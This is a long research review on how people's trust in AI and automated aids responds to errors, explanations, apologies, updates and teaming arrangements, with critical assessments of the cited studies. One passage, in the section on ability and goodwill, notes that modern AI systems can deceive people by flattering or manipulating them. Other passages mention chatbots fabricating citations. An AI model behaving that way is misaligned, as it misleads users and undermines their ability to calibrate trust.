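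Bids averaged 27 cents among people who had seen one error, 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. For someone who cares only about average earnings, those bids correspond to expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%. The tool had succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, so the bids varied much less than its record. People may have bid low for reasons other than trusting the tool too little. They had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams, and they may have doubted their skill or disliked the risk of losing money.

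People bid an average of 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). The experiment can't rule out that easy-task errors lowered bids by roughly 3 cents more than hard-task errors, which is about the effect of two additional errors. On a questionnaire, people did expect AI to be slightly less useful after easy-task errors than after hard-task ones. Easy-task errors may therefore have affected people's attitudes without changing their reliance enough for the experiment to detect.

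Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing *alignment*, which is how well a tool's pattern of successes and failures fits what the user expected, from *clarity*, which is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. A calculator's abilities are very different from a person's, since it is excellent at arithmetic and can't do anything else, but people use it without hesitation because they know this. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach because users can generalise from a few examples. Users can also reach clarity without alignment if they have enough experience or the pattern is obvious.

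In the experiment, errors on easy diagrams did not match expectations well, but the pattern was probably clear. Participants saw the diagrams in roughly increasing or decreasing order of difficulty, so the errors were grouped at the beginning or end. Chatbot failures aren't ordered this way, and an error on an easy question may reduce trust more when the user can't tell what else is affected. Anthis and colleagues suggested this explanation after seeing their results. They did not separately vary how easy the pattern was to learn, and they propose that future experiments do so.

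### Telling people why a system might fail

If unexplained errors cause people to lose too much trust, explaining the errors could prevent this. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) tested this idea in three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Participants looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and decided with help from an automated aid whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier.

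The students initially thought the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

This result casts doubt on the idea that explanations lead to appropriate trust. The explanation did not make the aid more accurate, so whether relying on it more helped or hurt people depended on how accurate their aid was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student working alone is right 80% of the time, and that an explanation raises the share of slides on which they simply accept the aid's answer from 30% to 60%. The student's accuracy rises from 83% to 86% if the aid is right 90% of the time, but falls from 74% to 68% if the aid is right only 60% of the time.

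An explanation of why an aid errs could do better than this if people used it to decide which verdicts to doubt. For example, a student who knew that the aid mistook tree stumps for soldiers could look more closely at slides with tree stumps. Cabrera and colleagues' warning about the two woodpeckers worked this way. But an explanation can also make errors seem understandable and therefore forgivable. Trust rises in both cases, so researchers can only tell them apart by checking whether people reject more of the wrong verdicts.

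In a driving-simulator experiment, 31 people played Tetris while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned partway through and went into a safe mode. Their average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, but returned to 5.7 after the car overtook one more vehicle. By the end of the main drive, they trusted the car about as much as the people who had seen no malfunction.

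The car also sometimes asked the driver to take over when it reached the limits of what it could do. Trust fell after the first request but soon recovered. It stayed lower after the second, which suggests that repeated interruptions may reduce trust for longer.

In a follow-up experiment with 47 people, some participants learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could interfere with the car's sensors. They also experienced a malfunction during practice. When the car malfunctioned later, their trust hardly changed (from 5.75 to 5.67), while trust among those without this preparation fell from 5.60 to 5.13. Only the second drop was statistically significant, but each of these groups had just 11 or 12 people, and the researchers did not test directly whether the two drops differed.

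A smaller drop is reasonable if the warning led people to expect malfunctions, because they then learn little from seeing one. But if they had thought malfunctions less likely before the warning, it should have lowered their trust before the drive, and there was no significant drop. The warning may instead have made malfunctions seem more acceptable. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research by Kocielnik and colleagues in which people's willingness to accept an imperfect AI depended on how designers framed its expected errors. The driving experiments measured only what people reported about the car, so they don't show whether the warned drivers watched the road more closely when a white truck was ahead, which would have been the best use of the warning.

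### Apologies, promises and repairs

Most research on winning back trust involves robots. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that explaining a failure and apologising for it is among the most effective methods. Specific explanations work better than a general admission that something went wrong. People also report trusting a robot more when it tries to fix its mistake, even imperfectly, than when it does nothing.

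Promises are riskier because they can backfire if the robot fails again. In one study covered by the review, a robot that promised to do better gained more trust than one that only explained its failure. In another, a robot that made a promise and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. This reaction makes sense, because the second failure shows that the fault remains and that the robot's promises are unreliable.

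*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that apologies, explanations and promises lose their ability to restore trust as failures accumulate. It also reports that accepting blame can work better than denying it, and that denial is sometimes worse than no response. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes mixed results for all these methods. In an experiment with repeated failures, none of them restored trust to its original level, though the robot may have failed again too soon for trust to recover.

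Many of these studies count more trust as success, which can be a mistake. According to *When Robots Say No*, the explanations that restored the most trust in one study blamed external factors. A developer who wanted to keep customers would have a reason to give such explanations whatever the true cause. In another study, people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot out of a building if it tried to repair their trust during its failure rather than afterwards. That result doesn't show whether they should have followed a robot that had just failed.

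A repair gives people good reason to trust a system more if it fixes the fault, but users often can't check whether it did. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a finding by Pareek and colleagues that merely telling users a model has been updated can help restore trust after a failure. It also cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system even when an update had made it worse. Users who read an update notice learn that the system has changed, so what they know about its errors may be out of date, but they get no evidence that the new version is better. Bansal and colleagues' game showed that an update can introduce errors users do not expect.

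Language models make the problem worse because they can apologise fluently without any change in their abilities. A chatbot can apologise for inventing a citation and then invent another. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked 162 people to compare three kinds of chatbot apology: a routine one, an empathetic one, and one that explained the mistake. People generally preferred the explanation but disagreed about the best response to a hallucination, where a model states something made up as fact. The study measured which apology people liked, not whether they relied on the chatbot appropriately afterwards. It also had no version without an apology, so it can't show how much apologising helped.

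Corrections may restore trust more than apologies do. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Han and Ko in which conspicuous errors sharply reduced trust, and later interactions that corrected the errors partly restored it. A correction that the user can check is at least some evidence of what the system can do.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of users, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant one. Those whose trust was unchanged may have ignored the evidence, or may have already known that language models make things up. Some of those who reported a significant drop first learned about hallucinations from an example in the survey. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure."

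A large drop in trust is warranted for someone who had assumed that chatbots do not make things up, because the example reveals a type of error and not just one mistake. But doubting every answer equally would not help them find the false ones. Another participant took a more useful approach, trusting the information completely when it was "ok to be wrong" and putting their trust at 70–80% when it had to be correct. The chatbot is no less accurate when the stakes are high, so the 70–80% figure is better understood as a rule for when to check.

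## Does treating an AI system as a teammate change what trust rests on?

In most experiments on AI advice, the system gives an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. Research on human-AI teaming studies work in which the person and the machine depend on each other. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) defines a team as a person and an autonomous agent that pursue a shared objective, rely on each other's different abilities to reach it, and respond to each other over more than one encounter. Asking a chatbot a single question does not meet this definition.

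Partners who depend on each other need to see what the other is doing, anticipate what it will do next, and be able to redirect it. Researchers call these properties observability, predictability and directability. Suppose an army officer commands a supply convoy and a software agent plans its route. The agent is observable if her screen shows the route it has chosen. It is predictable if she knows it will never send trucks onto an unpaved road without asking. It is directable if she can tell it to avoid a village and get a new route.

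Explanations mainly help with the first two. The US National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) therefore calls for research on directability alongside transparency and explanation. Knowing why the agent chose a bad route does little to help the officer if she can't change the route. The report also describes trust as depending on *responsivity*, how well a system adapts to the person and the situation.

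### Shared mental models

Human teams work better when their members understand the task and one another in similar ways. Psychologists call this shared understanding a *shared mental model*. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review, traces the idea to a 1993 paper on team training by Converse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas. Members with a shared model can predict what their teammates will need and do, which helps most when they have no chance to talk. For example, a nurse with such a model can have the right instrument ready before the surgeon asks for it.

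Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013), in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams*, use the 1993 paper's list of what team members need to know:

- the equipment and its limits
- the task, including what to do when something goes wrong
- who does what, and how members communicate
- each member's knowledge and skills

A robot is both equipment and a team member. The convoy officer needs to know how the route planner can fail, as she would with a truck, but also what information it has and which decisions it will refer to her, as she would with a lieutenant.

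For the mental model to be shared, the agent needs one too, and it must include estimates of what the officer wants, what she already knows and how busy she is. Suppose the agent detects that a bridge has closed. If the officer doesn't know, the convoy will be delayed by 40 minutes, while interrupting her is as bad as a 2-minute delay. If there is a 90% chance that she already knows, telling her saves 4 minutes on average (0.1 × 40), so the agent should interrupt. If the chance is 99%, telling her saves only 0.4 minutes, so it should not. An agent with no estimate of what she knows would have to treat both cases alike.

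That estimate can be wrong. If the agent counts an unread message as read, it will not report the closure again, and the officer will have no sign that anything is missing. In *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army report, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) also warn that an agent whose picture of the situation differs from the operator's may misinterpret her commands.

A team's shared understanding can also be wrong. The Royal Majesty's officers and its autopilot used the same wrong position for the ship because both took it from the same faulty source. Team members need some independent information to catch each other's errors.

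Little direct evidence shows that shared mental models improve human-AI teams. In a study by Hanna and Richards, people who reported a better shared model with a virtual agent also trusted it more. Those who trusted it more tended to be more committed to the task, and more committed people tended to perform better. But the participants rated the quality of the shared model themselves, so those who liked the agent may have given it higher ratings on everything. The 2022 review concludes that inconsistent terms and a lack of good measures are slowing progress in the field.

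### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), by military researchers, gives a more specific account of what an agent should show its operator. It describes three levels of information, adapted from Mica Endsley's theory of *situation awareness*, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and predicts what will happen next.

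| Level | What the agent shows | Example for the convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed action | "Switching to the eastern route" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "The main road is blocked, and the western route is too narrow for the trucks" |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts, and how uncertain that is | "Arrival at 10:40, with a 20% chance of a further delay" |

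Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only two of the three, the proposed action and its likely outcome. A prediction also gives her something to check. If the trucks have not arrived by the predicted time of 10:40, she has a reason to look into the plan, which an explanation of the agent's reasoning might not have given her.

Chen and colleagues expect people to trust an unreliable agent less when they are shown more about it, so they do not expect transparency to raise trust in general. They also warn that more information means more work for the operator. Barnes and colleagues summarise army simulations of convoy operations in which short written explanations of an agent's route suggestions reduced misuse, but adding superfluous information hurt performance.

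### Knowing the conditions behind the advice

An operator can also judge advice better by seeing the situation for herself. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, had online participants command a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decide whether to land a probe. In each of ten rounds, participants studied six charts of a proposed landing path and chose to go ahead or abort. They then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision.

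Before seeing the charts, some participants also learned about the surrounding conditions: the positions of navigation satellites, dust storms near the landing site and the angle of entry. Some only viewed this information, while others had to answer questions about it. A control group received none of it.

The AI was always right for 90 participants. For another 90, it was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather, but nobody told them this. Each participant worked with only one version, so none saw its accuracy fall.

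With the perfect AI, people who knew the conditions made better first decisions. They agreed with the AI 80% to 95% of the time before seeing its recommendation, compared with 60% to 85% for those who didn't know the conditions. After seeing the recommendation, all the groups agreed with it about 90% of the time, so knowing the conditions made no significant difference to the final result.

Engagement with the conditions mattered more when the AI could be wrong. The more participants had engaged with them, the less often they followed the AI's wrong recommendations (*p* = 0.0006), with the rate falling towards 40%. Even the best-informed participants therefore accepted many wrong recommendations, and they also reported more effort and mental demand.

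Overall agreement with the 60%-accurate AI did not differ significantly between the groups, but that figure mixes right and wrong recommendations.

In Srivastava and colleagues' study, knowing the conditions changed participants' reliance on the AI but did not significantly change their ratings of its capabilities (*p* = 0.48). The researchers conclude that this knowledge improved people's mental model of the AI and calibrated their trust, which goes further than their data support. Participants may have rejected bad advice because they understood the landing better, without learning anything about when the AI failed. Asking them to predict its failures in new weather would have helped to separate these explanations. The AI also had no model of its human partner, because the researchers fixed its responses in advance.

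### Ability and goodwill

People trust a colleague partly because she is competent and partly because they think she is on their side. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to machines. It separates *performance-based trust*, which rests on a system's reliability and competence, from *relationship-based trust*, which rests on whether the system seems sincere, ethical and benevolent.

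Matthews and colleagues propose that competence matters whether people see an AI as a tool or as a teammate, but that apparent goodwill matters mainly for a teammate. This would change how people respond when they disagree with the AI. Suppose the convoy agent sends half the officer's trucks to another unit. She will probably check its data and settings if she sees it as a tool, but if she sees it as a teammate, she may conclude that it is ignoring her or favouring the other unit. Lee and See had included a system's purpose as a basis of trust, but by purpose they meant its designers' intentions.

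The evidence for two kinds of trust is suggestive. One questionnaire describes 20 scenarios in which a robot helps to assess a security threat. In half of them the robot analyses physical evidence, such as traces of chemicals, and in the other half it judges people's behaviour, such as an aggressive posture. People's trust in the first kind of judgement and their trust in the second were related but distinct. However, someone who doubts that a robot can read posture doubts its competence, not its goodwill. The questionnaire is therefore clearer evidence that trust depends on the task than that there is a separate kind of trust based on relationships.

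Other studies have varied apparent goodwill directly. Air Force fighter pilots in a simulated mission collaborated better with an automated teammate that communicated benevolently. People also thought a chatbot was more benevolent when it used a warm style than a technical one. But developers can give any chatbot a warm style, so the style is weak evidence that the chatbot serves the user's interests.

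Users have good reason to ask about those interests. Matthews and colleagues note that modern AI systems can deceive people, for instance by flattering or manipulating them. But the usual ways of judging a colleague's goodwill are hard to apply to software. The National Academies committee describes a "strain test", which a team member passes by sacrificing something to help a teammate, such as a free evening. It is unclear what software would have to sacrifice for its help to count as the same kind of evidence.

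Goals can also conflict when nobody is deceiving anyone. Most research on trust assumes that team members share a goal, and the committee thinks researchers should examine that assumption. The convoy agent may have sent the trucks away because its data showed a greater need elsewhere, while the officer could see only her own shortage. She might then distrust an agent that had worked correctly. Better information about its accuracy would not settle this disagreement, which is about whose needs come first. The committee therefore wants researchers to measure cooperation as well as reliance, including whether people will give up some individual benefit for the team.

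### What predicts trust in AI

Trust may depend on a person's traits and a robot's appearance as well as on what the system can do. Two meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, have tested a wide range of influences on trust, and McGrath and colleagues summarise both.

| | Hancock and colleagues (2011): robots | Kaplan and colleagues (2021): AI |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The main influence on trust | A large influence, especially through performance and reliability, but also humanlike qualities and apparent transparency |
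| The person | Little influence | A significant influence, including expertise, culture and gender |
| The setting | Little influence | A significant influence, including risk and how long the team has worked together |

Reliability matters in both, which fits the idea that people learn from what they see a system do. But Kaplan, Kessler and Brill, in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, also found that some influences on trust are unrelated to how well the AI performs. They suggest that designers could use the findings to raise or lower trust as needed. However, such features may raise trust in a bad system as much as in a good one. Even a display that looks transparent can do this, because it may not help anyone find errors.

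A general tendency to trust does not always affect a particular decision. Srivastava and colleagues measured participants' trust in people and in technology before the Mars experiment, and neither predicted their decisions or their later trust in the AI.

Even the effect of a system's reliability depends on how reliable it was before. Ososky and colleagues describe an experiment in which an aid for diagnosing faults dropped from 100% to 80% accuracy. People who had seen the drop rated the aid's reliability lower than people whose aid had been 80% accurate all along. The drop had given them a reason to wonder whether the aid would get worse.

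Superficial cues can affect what people think a machine knows. In another study that Ososky and colleagues describe, people expected a robot that spoke Chinese to know more about Chinese landmarks than one that spoke English. A robot's language need not be a sign of what else it knows, though the same guess would be sensible about a person. Attachment can have more serious effects. A soldier in Iraq once ran across a battlefield under machine-gun fire to "rescue" his robot.

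People also trust systems because of what others say about them. The National Academies committee expects reputation and gossip to matter more as AI systems act with more autonomy. Reputation can be good evidence when it comes from people who have checked a system's work. But if ten colleagues praise a chatbot because they all heard the same success story, their praise adds almost no evidence beyond the story itself.

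### Do people and AI perform better together?

Teaming people with AI should be worthwhile if the two have different strengths. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023.

On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

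In the hotel-review task that Cabrera and colleagues used, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI improved people's accuracy by 14 points, but the AI alone was still 4 points more accurate than people using it. On the bird photographs, people with the AI were right 90% of the time, compared with 81% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone.

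Vaccaro and colleagues express such differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Human-AI combinations fell below the better of the two by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) and beat people alone by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 below it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

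Human-AI combinations fell short on tasks where people chose between options (−0.27). On tasks where people created something, such as text or images, the average was positive (0.19) but not significantly different from zero. Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

A later analysis found much the same pattern for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people working with AI scored 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI alone. The agents may have made mistakes in selecting papers or extracting figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

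In the new analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This doesn't show that explanations helped people spot errors, because people may just have agreed more often with an AI that was better than they were.

Most of these experiments involved little teamwork. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results against both baselines, although the tasks researchers chose to divide may have differed in other ways. When the work is divided, the person decides once which parts to trust the AI with, instead of judging every answer.

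Participants also had few chances to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people found out the right answers as they went along. When people got explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When they got both, the combination did better (0.30), although the credible interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, included zero. The gain is based on just 24 results, and no experiment varied whether people got feedback. Still, the pattern fits Marvin's game, where workers saw the result of every choice.

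Knowing exactly when to trust an AI helps a person only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, and the person chooses between the two diagnoses for each patient. If both are wrong about the same 20 patients, the person cannot get more than 80 right. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right for 96 patients, so a person who always knew which diagnosis to choose would get 96 right.

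People may not be the best judges of which answer to choose. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which combining answers from people and AI systems gave better results than either alone because they made different errors. Berger and colleagues note that such gains are well documented when researchers combine independent judgements statistically. The separate answers often contain useful information, but people have trouble using it when they must decide case by case whom to believe.

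### Teammate or tool?

Supporters of the word "teammate" think that "tool" no longer describes systems that pursue goals and adapt to people. Matthews and colleagues argue that someone who treats a socially capable AI as a tool may not discuss disagreements with it, and so may misunderstand its intentions and abilities. Operators of older automation often ignored the machine when they disagreed with it and used their own judgement, even when the machine was better. The teaming view also suggests useful design requirements, such as letting people redirect an agent's plan.

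Calling an AI system a teammate can also mislead. Barnes and colleagues call the relationship teaming but insist that a military agent is always subordinate to its human supervisor, as a soldier is to a commander. Human teammates also usually share some of the consequences of failure, which an AI system may not. Matthews and colleagues themselves warn that an overly positive view of an AI teammate can lead people to accept its statements uncritically. They think that viewing the AI as a tool may work better for technical disagreements, because it keeps attention on the evidence.

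Ososky and colleagues use working animals as a comparison. People can work closely with a dog while accepting that it is very good at some tasks and incapable of others. Thinking this way avoids the common mistake of assuming that an AI that is good at one thing will have the other abilities of a competent person.

Some evidence supports caution about presenting AI systems as humanlike. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, fewer people learned when to choose the AI if it had a name and appeared to type its answers than if it was a "black box". The experiment did not test the word "teammate" or involve teamwork. A direct test would have people work for some time with the same system, described either as a teammate or as something else, and compare how often they accepted its right and wrong answers.
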